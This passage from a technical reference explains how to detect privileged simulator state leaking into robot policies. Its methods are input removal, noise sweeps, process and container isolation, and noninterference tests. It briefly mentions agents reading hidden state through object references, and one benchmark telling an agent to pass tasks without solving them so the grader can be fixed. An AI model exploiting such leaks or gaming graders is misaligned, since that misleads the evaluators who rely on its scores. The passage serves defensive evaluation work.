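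In another condition, a restricted student could ask a coach for up to ten hints, and it scored 0.29 on its first attempt. The coach reads the current state of the student's simulation before each reply, so under the provenance rule its hints are privileged inputs, even though they contained no coordinates or numerical commands. The 0.29 is therefore an oracle score, although Aggarwal and Welleck present the condition as teaching a model that sees only what a real robot sees. A robot without such a coach should not be expected to match that score.

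Hsieh and colleagues measured how much privileged state helps during training. They trained simulated screwdriving policies in several ways, with five random seeds each. Reward was highest when both the actor and the critic had privileged information. It dropped noticeably when only the critic had it, and further when neither did. Longer training did not close the gap, but a student trained to copy the privileged policy nearly matched it using only the history of its joint readings.

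The paper's "privileged" inputs include some that the robot could estimate itself. The paper lists 54 extra numbers given to the screwdriving policy, 26 of which describe the positions, orientations and speeds of two fingertips. A hand can estimate these from its joint angles. The gap therefore measures the value of all the extra inputs together, including those that a declared feature set would list as derived.

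Privileged agents score higher because exact information is useful, so none of these gaps is evidence of a leak. The comparison is fair as long as the paper labels them as privileged. If anything, a leak makes the gap smaller, because it raises the score of the supposedly restricted agent. In the cube example, the oracle condition adds 32 points for the sensor-only policy and nothing for the fully leaking one. But a small gap doesn't prove a leak either, because a policy may have good enough sensors or fail for reasons unrelated to perception.

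### When a permitted field is too precise

A declaration is a claim about the code, and an allowlist won't catch every error in either one. The clearest example in the cube table is the policy with the error-free camera. It uses only declared fields, and it drops to 15% when the tester removes x̂, just as the sensor-only policy does. Removing x̂ shows that the policy depends on its camera, as it should, but doesn't reveal that the camera is better than any real one.

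The unusually high score and the missing oracle gap are reasons to look closer. The evaluator can then calculate the standard deviation of the error x̂ − x over a hundred scenes, which is enough to estimate it to within about 7%. If the declared standard deviation is 1.5 cm and the measured one is zero, the simulated camera is at fault.

This comparison tests each field separately, and only for the quantity that field is supposed to measure. It would therefore miss two of the earlier examples, the joint angles that reveal an object's mass and the two cameras whose errors are independent only in simulation.

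## Adding error to percepts and reading the performance curve

A tester can also look for leaks by adding error to a percept. If the arm's estimate of the cube's position, x̂, becomes less accurate, the arm should miss the cube more often. If it doesn't, the policy must be getting the position from somewhere else. In a percept-noise sweep, the tester repeats this check with increasing error and plots the success rate against it. The tester doesn't need to know in advance where a leak might be.

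### Running the sweep

1. Choose one percept and find every field computed from it. In the experiments of *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, the policies received an object's position twice, once on its own and once relative to the gripper. The author added noise to the position and then recomputed the relative one. Otherwise a policy could have recovered the true position by adding the gripper's position to the clean field.
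2. Add the error where the percept enters the policy, and leave the cube, the physics and the evaluator unchanged. *AVL-JEPA* (2026), a paper on networks that predict the effects of actions, follows this rule. It adds noise only to the policy's current camera image and keeps the goal image, the physics and the success check clean. It also stores pairs of clean and noisy images as proof that the noise reached the policy.
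3. Start the error in the first frame. A policy that locates the cube before the noise begins can simply remember where it is.
4. Increase the error from zero to several times what the task tolerates. The estimate already has some error, and independent errors add as squares, so 1 cm of existing error and 1.7 cm of added error make 2 cm in total.
5. Use the same scenes and random seeds at every level, and report an interval with each success rate. With 256 runs and a success rate of 68%, the 95% interval is about six percentage points either way.

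Some tests break the third rule for a good reason. *LIBERO-MAX* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tests whether policies adapt when something changes partway through a task. It pairs each run that has a change with a run that has none, using the same seed and the same actions up to the change. When the change was the onset of sensor noise, the Fast-WAM policy fell from 43.4% to 0.3%. The pairing is worth copying in a leak test because it removes differences unrelated to the noise.

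### The expected curve

Suppose the cube is 4 cm wide and the gripper opens to 8 cm, so the arm can be off by up to r = 2 cm. The policy steers once to x̂ = x + e, where e is normally distributed around zero with standard deviation σ. The grasp works if e lies between −r and r. Dividing by σ turns e into a standard normal variable, so the probability of success is

Φ(r/σ) − Φ(−r/σ) = 2Φ(r/σ) − 1.

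A policy that steers to the true position x does not depend on σ, so its curve is flat at 100%.

Now suppose the policy also receives a leaked position with an error of its own. This error has standard deviation τ and is independent of e. The best weighted average of the two gives x̂ the weight w = τ²/(σ² + τ²) and the leaked position the rest. The variance of the result is

w²σ² + (1 − w)²τ² = σ²τ² / (σ² + τ²).

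As σ grows, the policy relies more on the leaked position, and its error approaches τ. The table shows the results for τ = 2 cm.

| Error σ of x̂ | Sensor-only policy | Leak, best weights at every σ | Leak, weights fixed at σ = 1 cm | True position |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 95.4% | 97.5% | 97.5% | 100% |
| 2 cm | 68.3% | 84.3% | 77.5% | 100% |
| 4 cm | 38.3% | 73.6% | 46.5% | 100% |
| 8 cm | 19.7% | 69.7% | 24.5% | 100% |

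With the best weights, success levels off at 2Φ(r/τ) − 1, which is 68.3%. The height P of such a plateau limits how imprecise the other source can be:

τ ≤ r / Φ⁻¹((1 + P)/2),

where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of Φ. A plateau at 90%, for example, means that the other source is accurate to 1.2 cm or better, provided its error is normally distributed. It may be more accurate than that, because the policy may be using it badly.

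To use the best weights at every σ, a policy has to estimate the current noise in x̂. A frozen network often can't, so it keeps the weights it learned in training. The fourth column shows a policy that learned to give x̂ a weight of 0.8 when σ was 1 cm. Its success falls more slowly than the sensor-only policy's but never levels off, because four fifths of the added error still reaches the gripper. A tester who looks only for a plateau would miss this leak.

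The slope is harder to interpret than a plateau. If the leaked position is exact and x̂ has a fixed weight w, the success rate is 2Φ(r/(wσ)) − 1, which is the sensor-only curve stretched sideways by a factor of 1/w. The half-leaking policy from the previous section has w = ½, so it does as well with 4 cm of error as the sensor-only policy does with 2 cm. But a sensor-only policy with a gripper that tolerated 4 cm would have the same curve. The tester therefore has to measure r separately, for instance by sending the gripper to points at known distances from the cube.

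Testing with large errors also takes far fewer runs. Distinguishing the sensor-only policy from the one with the 2 cm leak and the best weights takes about 1,300 runs of each at σ = 1 cm, but only about 30 of each at σ = 4 cm. These counts give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

### Offsets, fresh noise, delay and dropout

The formula assumes one error per run. Real percepts go wrong in several ways, and each needs its own sweep.

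A constant offset is the most useful error for finding leaks because it is the hardest for a policy without access to privileged state to remove. For example, the tester can shift x̂ by δ in every frame, in addition to its usual error of 1 cm.

| Offset δ | Sensor-only policy | Half weight on the true position | True position only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 cm | 95.4% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1 cm | 84.0% | 99.9% | 100% |
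| 2 cm | 50.0% | 97.7% | 100% |
| 4 cm | 2.3% | 50.0% | 100% |

With an offset, the tester can also measure directly where the policy aims, which takes far fewer runs than counting successes. If the offset moves x̂ 1 cm to the right, a sensor-only policy should close its gripper 1 cm further right, and the half-leaking policy only 0.5 cm.

Some policies respond weakly to everything, so a weak response doesn't prove a leak. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* controls for this by comparing a 10 mm shift in the reading with a 10 mm shift in the real object, with no error added to the reading. Until the gripper touches the object, a policy with no other source of information receives the same inputs in both cases, so its aim should shift by the same amount. A leaking policy's aim would shift more when the real object moves than when only the reading does.

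Across 16 policies built from simple networks, the responses to a false reading and to a real move had a correlation of 0.94. The real move shifted the aim slightly more, by an average of 0.06 of the displacement. Three policies trained on very noisy readings followed even the real object only 60–81% of the way, so their weak response to a false reading was mostly a weak response to displacement in general. The comparison was designed to test whether training on noisy readings protects a policy, but it would also work as a leak test.

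Fresh noise in every frame is easier to overcome because it averages out, like the noise in the joint readings. Averaging sixteen independent frames reduces an error of 4 cm to 1 cm, which raises success without a leak from 38.3% to 95.4%. *Assembling Two Parts in One Hand* (Pei, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested fresh noise and offsets separately. Its simulated robot hand, trained with 1 cm of noise in the objects' positions, has to push a plunger into a syringe or a cap onto a bottle.

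With 3 cm of fresh noise, performance on both tasks stayed above 60%, measured by a reward for bringing the parts together. With a large constant offset, the syringe policy did worse than one trained without object positions. If the policy had been receiving the true positions through a leak, its performance should not have fallen that far.

The difference also matters in training. *NeuRIO* (2026) describes a network that estimates where robots are relative to each other. Its overall position error after transfer from simulation was 14.1 cm when it was trained with simulated sensor failures that lasted for several frames, as real ones do, and 23.7 cm when failures occurred independently in each frame.

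Delay only matters if something moves. A cube on a table is in the same place 0.2 seconds later, so the curve should be flat. On a conveyor belt moving at 10 cm/s, the same delay makes x̂ wrong by 2 cm, the largest error the gripper tolerates. But a policy that estimates the belt's speed from earlier images can correct for the delay, so its curve would also be flat.

Dropout removes the percept altogether. If each frame has a 50% chance of being missing and the policy gets ten frames, it loses all of them in only about one run in a thousand. The tester therefore has to remove the percept for whole runs, as in the previous section. On a 20 cm strip, where the best fixed guess now works 20% of the time, a sensor-only policy with 1 cm of error should succeed in about 58% of runs if x̂ is missing in half of them.

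*PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for agents in simulated homes, hid some of the visible objects from an agent based on GPT-5.2. The agent's success rate was 74% with perfect perception, 72% with a fifth of those objects hidden, and 64% with two fifths hidden. The agent could recover by walking closer, because the benchmark reveals hidden objects at short range. This is a legitimate reason for a shallow curve, although the agent's perception in these runs otherwise came from the simulator.

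### Flat curves without a leak

A policy can resist errors in one percept because it has other permitted information. *Seeing Through the Displaced Frame* (Chang, Chuang and colleagues, 2026) has the best example, a sweep in which a simulated arm had to insert an 8 mm peg into a hole with a clearance of 0.114 mm. Each run added a random error to the hole's estimated position and kept that error constant throughout. The error also shifted the coordinates in which the arm received its commands.

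The experiment compared three policies. The official policy for the task had the faulty estimate and force readings but no cameras. An oracle policy received the true error. A student, trained to imitate the oracle, had the faulty estimate, force readings and two cameras. Each figure comes from three training seeds, with 256 runs per seed.

| Policy | No error | 1 mm | 2.5 mm | 5 mm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
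| Official | 98.7% | 97.3% | 73.7% | 31.8% |
| Student | 98.3% | 98.6% | 98.3% | 96.6% |
| Oracle | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.7% | 99.3% |

The official policy's curve is close to the theoretical one. The peg can miss in two directions, so 1 − exp(−r²/2σ²) replaces the one-axis formula. With r = 4.2 mm, it gives 76% at σ = 2.5 mm and 30% at σ = 5 mm. This value of r, the tolerance, is much larger than the clearance, probably because the arm can find the hole by touch if the peg lands close enough.

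The student's information comes from the cameras, even though its curve looks like that of a policy with a leak. The evidence is a second sweep on a physical arm, with no simulator to read. The student inserted the peg in 90% of trials without added error and in 80% with 5 mm of error. A policy without cameras fell from 87% to 20%. Each figure rests on 30 trials, so the student's drop could be due to chance.

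Two policies with the same inputs can perform very differently without using privileged state, so one policy's curve is not a standard for the other. Chang and colleagues trained the same student network, with the same two cameras, on demonstrations by the official policy, which didn't know the error and so never corrected for it. This student succeeded in only 31.5% of runs at 5 mm. The student trained on the oracle's demonstrations succeeded in 88.7%, even before a further round of training.

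Testing larger errors can distinguish a good camera from a leak. The student's success rate fell to 88.8% at 10 mm, twice the largest error in its training, and to 55.5% at 20 mm. But the oracle's performance also dropped beyond the training range, so even a full leak may not produce a perfectly flat curve. A more direct check is to degrade the camera images along with the estimate, just as a tester has to remove overlapping fields together.

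The second source can be another program instead of another sensor. *In-Context VLA* (2026) adds errors of up to 30 pixels to the object positions reported by a detector. Configurations that could fall back on a second way of locating the object lost much less performance than a configuration with only the detector.

Learning where the cubes usually are has the same effect. If their positions are normally distributed around a fixed spot with a standard deviation of 2 cm, a policy that has learned this distribution but has no leak has exactly the same curve as the policy with the 2 cm leak. Nearly fixed positions, like those in LIBERO's Object suite, would make a sweep useless. The tester should spread the positions widely and mark the score of the best constant on the plot.

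A flat curve is suspicious only if it is well above the score of a policy that ignores x̂ and always aims at the middle, since that policy's curve is also flat. Training on noisy readings can push a policy partway toward this behavior. In one group of policies in *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor*, those trained with more noise did worse. With perfect readings, policies trained without noise picked up and placed a can in 100% of trials, compared with 22% for those trained with 24 mm of noise.

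### Leaks that a sweep misses

A leak that the policy rarely uses barely changes the curve. Suppose a program reads the cube's position from the simulator only when the vision software finds nothing, which happens in 5% of runs. With 4 cm of error, the leak raises the success rate from 38.3% to 41.4%. Detecting that difference takes about 4,000 runs with the leak and 4,000 without. It's more efficient to check the success rate in only the runs where the vision software found nothing, which should be no better than chance if there is no leak.

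The sweep also fails if the tester adds the error too early. Suppose the environment keeps the cube's position in one record, and both the simulated vision software and a grasp-planning tool read it. If the tester adds the error to that record, the tool returns the faulty position too. A policy that relies entirely on the tool then misses the cube as often as one that uses no privileged state, and passes the test. The tester can catch this by comparing the errors in the two values, because two separate estimates would almost never be wrong by exactly the same amount.

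Adding noise during training doesn't test for leaks at run time. *PACT* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) retrains finished robot policies to avoid dangerous movements such as poking an egg. The training signal depends on true object poses, which the policy doesn't receive when it runs. The method still worked when the retraining added noise to this privileged state of up to 12% of the state's overall size, or about 2 cm. This measures how accurate the poses have to be for the retraining to succeed, which matters because the poses for the physical robots had to be estimated from camera data. But the noise was never in the policy's inputs, so the result would be the same whether or not the policy had a leak.

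### Sweeps on monitors

Suppose a monitor reports that the arm has lifted the cube whenever the cube's estimated height is more than 2 cm above its resting place. A successful lift raises the cube by 4 cm, and half of all attempts succeed. A monitor that uses the true height is always right. If the height estimate has an error of 1, 2 or 4 cm, the monitor is right 97.7%, 84.1% or 69.1% of the time, by the same calculation as for telling the light block from the heavy one.

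The tester has to plot missed events and false alarms separately, because either one alone can mislead. *Lost in Fog* (2026) tests a monitor for driving models with increasing noise in the camera images. The share of dangerous cases the monitor caught fell from 79% at noise level 10 to 60% at level 30, then stayed about the same, with 63% at level 70. Over the same levels, the share of safe cases in which it raised an alarm rose from 4% to 11% and then to 27%, so the monitor kept getting worse after level 30.

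A falling curve doesn't prove that a monitor is deployable either. In this test, every noisy image came with a clean copy for comparison, which a car on the road wouldn't have. The paper says so and doesn't claim that the monitor could run in a car.

### Published sweeps and the Habitat challenge

Robotics papers often include noise sweeps, nearly always to show that a policy is robust. For example, *Play2Perfect* (2026) trains policies for four assembly tasks with errors of 1 cm and 5° in the objects' poses, then shows that they tolerate larger errors. No published sweep, on a policy or a monitor, appears to have had the stated purpose of detecting a leak. The nearest is an experiment in *Minimal Recurrent Behavioral Memory for Imitation under Partial Observability*, which varies the size of a planted leak but keeps the sensor noise fixed at 2 mm. This reference therefore derives its own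 curves for the cube, and nobody has yet checked them against a real policy with a known leak.

The history of the Habitat challenge, a yearly contest in simulated navigation, shows how an exact input can hide the effect of noise elsewhere. An agent must reach a point whose coordinates it receives at the start. In 2019 it also had a GPS+Compass sensor, which constantly supplied the exact distance and direction to the goal, according to *Occupancy Anticipation for Efficient Exploration and Navigation* (2020), which describes an entry to the 2020 contest.

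*Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (Deitke, Batra and colleagues, 2022) reports that the best entry of 2019 scored 0.948 out of 1 on a measure that combines success with directness of route. For 2020 the organisers removed the sensor, added noise to the camera images and the robot's movements, and made collisions more realistic. The best score fell to 0.21, and the winning agent reached the goal in 28% of runs.

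In *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?*, Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues (2022) worked out which change was responsible. They gave an agent the exact GPS+Compass sensor back but kept the noise in its camera and movements, and it succeeded in 99.8% of runs. A sweep of the camera noise on this agent would probably have produced an almost flat curve up to that level, from which a tester could have inferred that the agent was getting its position from something other than the images. GPS+Compass was a declared input, so using it broke no rules, but a robot indoors can't rely on such a sensor.

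The collapse also made navigation seem more dependent on exact localisation than it is. Methods from the earlier contest succeeded in about 5% of runs when researchers applied them directly to the new one. Partsey and colleagues trained a network to estimate the robot's movement from successive images and reached 94%. The winner of the 2021 contest reached 96%, compared with a maximum of 99% for an agent with the exact sensor.

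## Running the policy and the simulator in separate processes

Removing inputs and adding noise can reveal a leak through its effect on the score. Engineers can also prevent most direct reads of simulator state by running the policy in a separate process that can't access the simulator's memory. A physical robot already has this separation, because its computer doesn't store the exact position of a cube on the table.

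### Processes, containers and messages

A process is a running program with its own address space, the memory its instructions can use. The operating system normally blocks a process from accessing another process's memory. If the policy and the simulator share a process, the policy's code can read the cube's true position x from memory. Address-space separation puts them in two processes, so that data pass between them only through an interface, a defined set of requests and replies.

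Separate processes can still share files, and some systems let one process inspect another that belongs to the same user. Engineers therefore often put the policy and the simulator in separate containers. A container is a group of processes with its own view of the machine's files, network and other processes.

In a shared process, the environment can pass the policy an object that contains a reference, the memory address of another object. Between processes, the simulator has to serialise its reply, or convert it into a sequence of bytes. For the arm and the cube, the reply might contain a 640 by 480 colour image (921,600 bytes), seven joint angles, seven joint speeds, the gripper opening and a time stamp. A memory address in the reply would be useless to the policy because it refers to a location in the simulator's address space. The policy receives copies of the values and can't use them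 to reach the simulator's own objects.

The sender also needs an allowlist, or the message could include the reward and diagnostic values that many simulated environments return with each observation. A typed schema can serve as the allowlist, since it fixes the name, type and size of every permitted field and rejects all others.

### Why restricting imports is not enough

Wu and colleagues consider it insufficient for a test to leave the policy in the simulator's process and forbid it to import the simulator's library, because an object passed to the policy may still refer to its privileged host.

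Suppose the policy receives a "camera" object with a single function, which returns an image. To render the image, the object needs a reference to the simulator, which stores x. The policy's code can therefore reach x through the object without importing anything. Python doesn't prevent this, because it treats parts of an object as private only by convention. A leak can also happen unintentionally, for example when a language model that writes robot programs lists an object's contents to learn what it offers, then uses a field that the object's developers never meant to provide.

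When the policy and the simulator run in separate processes, the policy's camera object only sends a request and unpacks the reply, so inspecting that object reveals nothing about the cube.

### DeCoNav-Act's isolation rules

The household benchmark DeCoNav-Act runs its simulator and evaluator separately from the agents and their tools. Keeping the tools on the agents' side matters because a tool on the simulator's side could still look up x.

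Agents connect through a typed public schema instead of receiving the simulator's own environment object. Their workspace must not mount certain files, meaning that these files must not be available inside it. For the arm and the cube, they would reveal the following:

| Withheld item | What it would reveal |
|---|---|
| Task source files | The cube's starting position |
| Evaluator logs | The cube's movements and the results of the success check |
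| Reference trajectories | A gripper path that works |
| Hidden scene assets | Exact shapes, including sides no camera has captured |
| Simulator's object registry | A list of the objects in the scene |

Error messages and exported visualisations also cross the boundary between the two processes. A planner's error might read "goal collides with cube at 42.0 cm", and a debugging video might show a box around every object. The filter has to replace the error with something like "no path found" and remove the boxes.

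The public task descriptions contain no simulator identifiers or exact coordinates. Agents can make up their own labels for objects they detect. The audit includes an attempt to access the environment object directly, which the system must refuse.

### Other designs from late 2026

*Embodied First Exam* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests coding agents on 1,156 simulated tasks with 47 robots. In the Privileged setting, the agent and the simulator share a container, so the agent can read the full state and restart the scene without limit. For most tasks, it then submits a list of low-level robot commands, which a verifier replays in another container. If the agent moved an object by editing its own copy of the simulator, the edit has no effect on the replay.

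In the Standard setting, the simulator runs in a separate container and answers requests over a network connection. The agent can request the robot's specifications, camera images and joint readings, and can send movement commands. In some suites it can also request calculations on the robot's geometry. The service never sends object poses, pixel labels, scene files, the success rule or the random seed. With the same software, the seed can be enough to reconstruct the whole scene.

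*RoboARC* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same two layouts for 90 physical puzzles, such as untying a rope or passing a part through a narrow gap. RoboARC is also one of the exam's suites, and the two share some authors, so the results below are not independent.

*CodeActionBench* (Lyu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) defines its boundary by what the robot interface returns. Agents get camera calibration, feedback from the robot and its contacts, and colour images without depth. The agents themselves select points in the images, and a geometry tool turns these into 3D estimates. Programs that an agent writes have the same limits as its direct requests. The best agent succeeded in 73.3% of attempts and the worst in 2.7%, but all had the same access, so the scores don't measure how much privileged state would help.

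*World In-Context Learning for Agentic Robot Manipulation* runs the simulator, the motion planner and the vision models as separate services that exchange typed messages. At the start of each episode, a central hub sets which tools each role may use. Automated tests check that the hub refuses privileged tools during evaluation, that only one module has a route to privileged state, and that the text the model receives in practice and scored runs contains nothing specific to one task. Engineers can rerun such tests after every code change, but a test of access by role can't determine whether the role was given the right access. The services pass large arrays such as images by reference, so the storage that holds them needs the same restrictions as the messages.

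### Scores with the simulator inside and outside the container

Agents do much better when they share a container with the simulator. These are the average success rates in RoboARC over three runs of all 90 tasks:

| Agent's language model | Simulator inside (Privileged) | Simulator outside (Standard) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 85.6% | 42.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 81.1% | 34.8% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80.7% | 29.3% |
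| Gemini 4 Argon | 73.3% | 30.7% |
| Kimi 3.1 Pro | 31.5% | 7.0% |
| DeepSeek v4.1 Flash | 10.7% | 5.6% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 4.4% | 4.1% |

In the exam, GPT-6 Astra solved 77% of 391 hard tasks in the Privileged setting and 30% in the Standard setting. Access to hidden state was not the only difference between the settings. Privileged agents can restart the scene without limit, so they can practice and submit only a solution that worked, whereas Standard agents get no restarts unless the task grants some. In RoboARC, Privileged agents also share the simulator's graphics processor, which Standard agents cannot use.

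Both papers therefore gave GPT-6 Astra some of the missing help while keeping the simulator outside its container. RoboARC did this on 15 puzzles that the agent had solved in the Privileged setting but failed in the Standard one.

| Help added to the Standard interface | Exam, 391 tasks | RoboARC, 15 puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 28% | 24% |
| Exact object state (in RoboARC, poses and shapes) | 45% | 60% |
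| Unlimited resets | 53% | 42% |
| Both | 68% | 73% |

In the exam, object state adds 15 to 17 points, depending on whether the agent also has resets, and resets add 23 to 25. State therefore accounts for only about a third of the gap between 28% and the Privileged score of 77%. An agent with both state and resets still scores nine points below Privileged, which could be due to the simulator's code, the different form of submission or variation between runs.

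State matters more in the RoboARC experiment, perhaps because its agent also got the shapes of the parts. Poses alone added 4 points and shapes alone 13, but together they added 36. To pass a part through a narrow opening, the agent needs to know both the part's location and its outline. In the exam, too, exact state alone helped little at stages that require precision. Of 91 earlier failures at such stages, a second run with the state solved 21%, while a run with neither the state nor a success signal solved 19%. The RoboARC figures come from 45 runs per row on puzzles selected for a large performance gap, so they probably overstate the benefit for other puzzles.

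The exam tests time pressure separately. The simulation pauses while the agent thinks in the Standard setting and keeps running in the Realtime setting. On the 54 tasks with both versions, GPT-6 Astra solved 23 in Standard and 17 in Realtime, while Gemini 4 Argon solved 15 in Standard and 5 in Realtime. A Standard score can therefore overestimate performance for a robot that has to catch a ball, even if there is no leak.

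Allowing repeated attempts also raises the success rate. In CodeActionBench, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 73.3% of individual attempts, but it solved 22 of the 25 tasks (88%) at least once in three attempts at the same scene.

### What the boundary blocks

If engineers build the boundary correctly, hidden simulator state can affect the policy's actions only through messages between the two processes. This separation blocks undeclared memory reads, including ones nobody thought to look for, however the policy works. But engineers still need to check the contents of the messages and of the policy's own memory.

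| Leak in the cube task | Blocked by separation? |
|---|---|
| The policy reads x from a simulator object | Yes |
| A grasp tool on the policy's side reads x | Yes |
| A grasp tool on the simulator's side reads x and returns a grasp | No |
| The simulator sends its exact robot pose as "odom" | No |
| The simulated camera has no error | No |
| The policy stored "42 cm from the base" during development | No |

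The controlled runs in the exam show that separating the processes does little to control what data passes between them. The simulator stayed in its own container, but one additional query for object state raised the success rate from 28% to 45%. Wang and colleagues added that query openly, as an oracle condition, but a server that sent the same values by mistake would have the same effect.

RoboARC's Standard interface is a less obvious case. Along with images and joint readings, it sends the contact forces and penetration depths that the grader checks. Penetration depth is how far two simulated bodies overlap, which no sensor can measure because real solid parts don't overlap. The exam's documentation describes the contact data as safety telemetry that never gives an object's pose, but the data can still reveal that a part is touching the side of a gap. A real robot would need suitable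 sensors to detect that. The experiment on 15 puzzles doesn't measure how much the contact data helps, because the agent had it in every run.

### Remaining channels

Files can leak privileged information, just as messages can. In the exam, the agent's container shares no writable folder with the simulator or the verifier, and Wang and colleagues removed the original benchmarks' expert policies and demonstrations from the container. Network access is another risk, because a public benchmark's task files may be online. In all but one suite, the agent's software can reach only its language model and software package registries.

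Reply times can also leak information. Suppose a simulator needs 5 ms to compute a step in free space and 8 ms when the gripper touches something, with random variation of 1 ms. By the formula for two noisy readings, a single reply time is enough to detect contact with 93% accuracy. This information would be privileged on a robot without touch sensors. The server can prevent the leak by sending every reply after the same delay, say 20 ms. The exam's Realtime setting should reduce the problem, because the service answers each command immediately and advances the physics on a fixed schedule.

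Termination is harder to handle because the policy can infer from a continuing episode that it hasn't yet succeeded, even if it never receives a message about success. Suppose the arm must put the cube within 1.5 cm of an unmarked point on a 20 cm strip, and the episode ends as soon as the cube is there. The arm can put the cube down, wait, and move it 3 cm along if the episode continues. Seven placements cover the whole strip, whereas a single blind guess would work only 15% of the time.

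Most of the exam's suites end the episode at the first success. RoboDojo continues the episode so that the agent can't use the ending as a success check. An attempt still passes if the success rule held at any point, so the seven placements would work even without that signal. For 21 of CodeActionBench's 25 tasks, only the final state counts, and the verifier never returns its verdict. The agent has to judge from its own observations when to stop, as a real robot would.

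Developers should test the information boundary and the grader separately. Before adding a suite to the exam, Wang and colleagues tell an agent to pass the suite's tasks without solving them, and they fix the grader if the agent succeeds. This tests the grader well, but it would probably miss an agent that obtained a hidden pose and then completed the task properly.

### Speed and debugging

Sending messages between the processes takes time, which matters more when each step is short. Suppose a request and its reply add 2 ms. A 33 ms control step becomes 6% longer, but a 0.1 ms step in a simple training simulation becomes 21 times as long. Engineers can avoid most of this delay by training in a shared process and testing in separate ones.

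No paper appears to have measured the same policy with and without the process boundary. *World In-Context Learning* gives a rough upper limit on the time the boundary adds in one system. With GPT-6.1-Sol, a scored episode took a median of 6.4 minutes, about 80% of it spent waiting for the language model. Simulation, planning, vision and messages together took the remaining 1.3 minutes or so, and removing the boundary could save only part of that.

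Separation also makes debugging harder. A developer can't pause the policy and look up x in the same program, and a filtered error such as "no path found" gives little help. One solution is to keep two logs with the same run number, a complete one for the developer and a filtered one for the policy. The developer should read complete logs only from development scenes, because constants tuned on the test scenes would leak privileged state into the policy.

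When the policy and the simulator run in separate processes, the messages between them completely record the inputs the policy received through the interface. Testers can check this record against the policy's declared inputs or replay it for a noninterference test. Engineers can also replace the simulator with a physical robot that answers the same requests.

In RoboARC, Wang and colleagues connected two agents to a real arm through the same kind of interface, with three cameras, and had them guide a loop along a wire without touching it. GPT-6 Astra covered an average of 65% of the wire before the first touch in its first four trials and 94% in the next four. Claude Opus 5.5 averaged 35% and then 63%. The two agents rank in the same order as in the Standard results in simulation, but this is a single game with two agents. Because both agents improved over eight consecutive trials, the later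 figures are also hard to compare with a benchmark that allows one attempt.

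## Changing hidden state and planting known leaks

Even when the policy runs in its own process, a tool on the simulator's side can put hidden state into a permitted message. A noninterference test checks for this by running the same computation twice, with the same permitted inputs and random seed but different hidden state. If there is no leak, the two outputs must be identical, because only the hidden state differs between the runs.

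### One pair of runs

Take the cube behind the screen again. It is 10 cm left of the middle, and the arm hasn't yet leaned over to look.

1. Run the simulation up to the moment to be tested. Save the random seed and the permitted history, including the policy's own commands.
2. Copy the simulator's state into a second world.
3. In the copy, move the cube 20 cm to the right, still behind the screen. Check that the camera image there is the same, because a policy may legitimately use a shadow that falls past the screen.
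4. Connect the policy and its tools to the original world, give them the saved history and seed, and record the output. Then do the same with the copy.
5. Compare the two outputs. For a tool, the output includes error messages and timeouts.

A policy that guesses left or right at random passes this test, because the same seed produces the same guess. If a grasp tool reads the cube's true position x, its suggested grasp moves by 20 cm. Even with a weight of one tenth on the true position, the grasp moves by 2 cm, so a single pair reveals the leak. Finding a leak of that weight by removing inputs took about 3,700 runs.

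The method also works for a cube in plain view if the tester gives the policy the saved image in both worlds. In the copy, the image shows the cube in the wrong place. Unlike a policy that reads x, a policy without the leak follows the image in both worlds. This test detects a direct read of x even if the simulated camera is perfect. Statistics from ordinary runs can't detect it in that case because the image and x always agree.

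The idea comes from computer security. *Testing Noninterference, Quickly* (Hriţcu, Lampropoulos and colleagues, 2014) tests small abstract computers that are supposed to keep secret data out of public results. Under its basic definition of noninterference, if two runs start from states that differ only in secret data and both finish, an observer of the public data must not be able to tell the final states apart. The definition ignores runs that never finish, so a program could satisfy it and still reveal a secret by getting stuck. Someone testing a robot policy should therefore count a timeout as an output.

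### Why the test covers a single computation

Wu and colleagues' audit of their household benchmark, DeCoNav-Act, includes a noninterference test for pure planning or observation tools, which return an answer without moving the robot. In a "shadow world", the tester changes an object that no robot has observed, and the tool's answer must stay the same.

Later physical outcomes may differ once a robot encounters the changed object. In the cube example, the two runs stay identical until the arm leans over. The camera then shows the cube on the left in one run and on the right in the other, so a competent policy should reach in different directions. A test that compared whole episodes would reject every policy that uses its camera. To cover more of an episode, the tester can repeat the test at each step, giving both runs the same recorded history up to that step.

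The paper describes the test but gives no detection results, so its success rate on real leaks is unknown. The test should catch the reads of simulator state that the same team found by inspecting ASPIRE's code. If a navigation function uses the simulator's map, moving an unseen chair into the planned path in the shadow world should change the route the function returns.

### Mistakes in the copied world

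The test depends on an accurate copy. *CALVIN-MAX* (2026), a benchmark that changes something while a robot carries out a task, reports drift of up to 1 cm when a saved simulator state is restored within a process. If the tester renders a new image from the restored state, the estimated position of a visible cube can shift by 1 cm, which shifts the command even of a policy that doesn't use privileged state. Using the recorded images avoids this false alarm.

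*CALVIN-MAX* also has a null control, in which the benchmark replays a run and changes nothing. A noninterference test needs the same control. If a leak-free policy's outputs differ between the original run and the replay, the test is faulty, and the tester has to fix it before trusting any alarm. Similarly, the audit software in *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy* must reproduce an episode exactly, so that any difference after an intervention is due to the intervention.

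*CALVIN-MAX* saves each policy's internal state, such as queued actions, so that replays match. Doing the same in a leak test can hide a leak. If a program reads x at the start of the episode and stores it, and the tester copies its memory into both runs, the program aims at the same stored position both times and passes. The tester should instead restart the program in the changed world and feed it the recorded history from the first step, so that it rebuilds its memory. The tester should also restart any tools, because a planner may load obstacle shapes only once.

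Some language models don't accept a random seed, so their outputs can differ even in a null pair. This variation can be large. *SEAR* (2026), a study of language-model agents that develop robot policies, reports 276 combinations of model and task in which two runs both scored zero. In 22.5% of these, a third run under the same conditions scored above zero.

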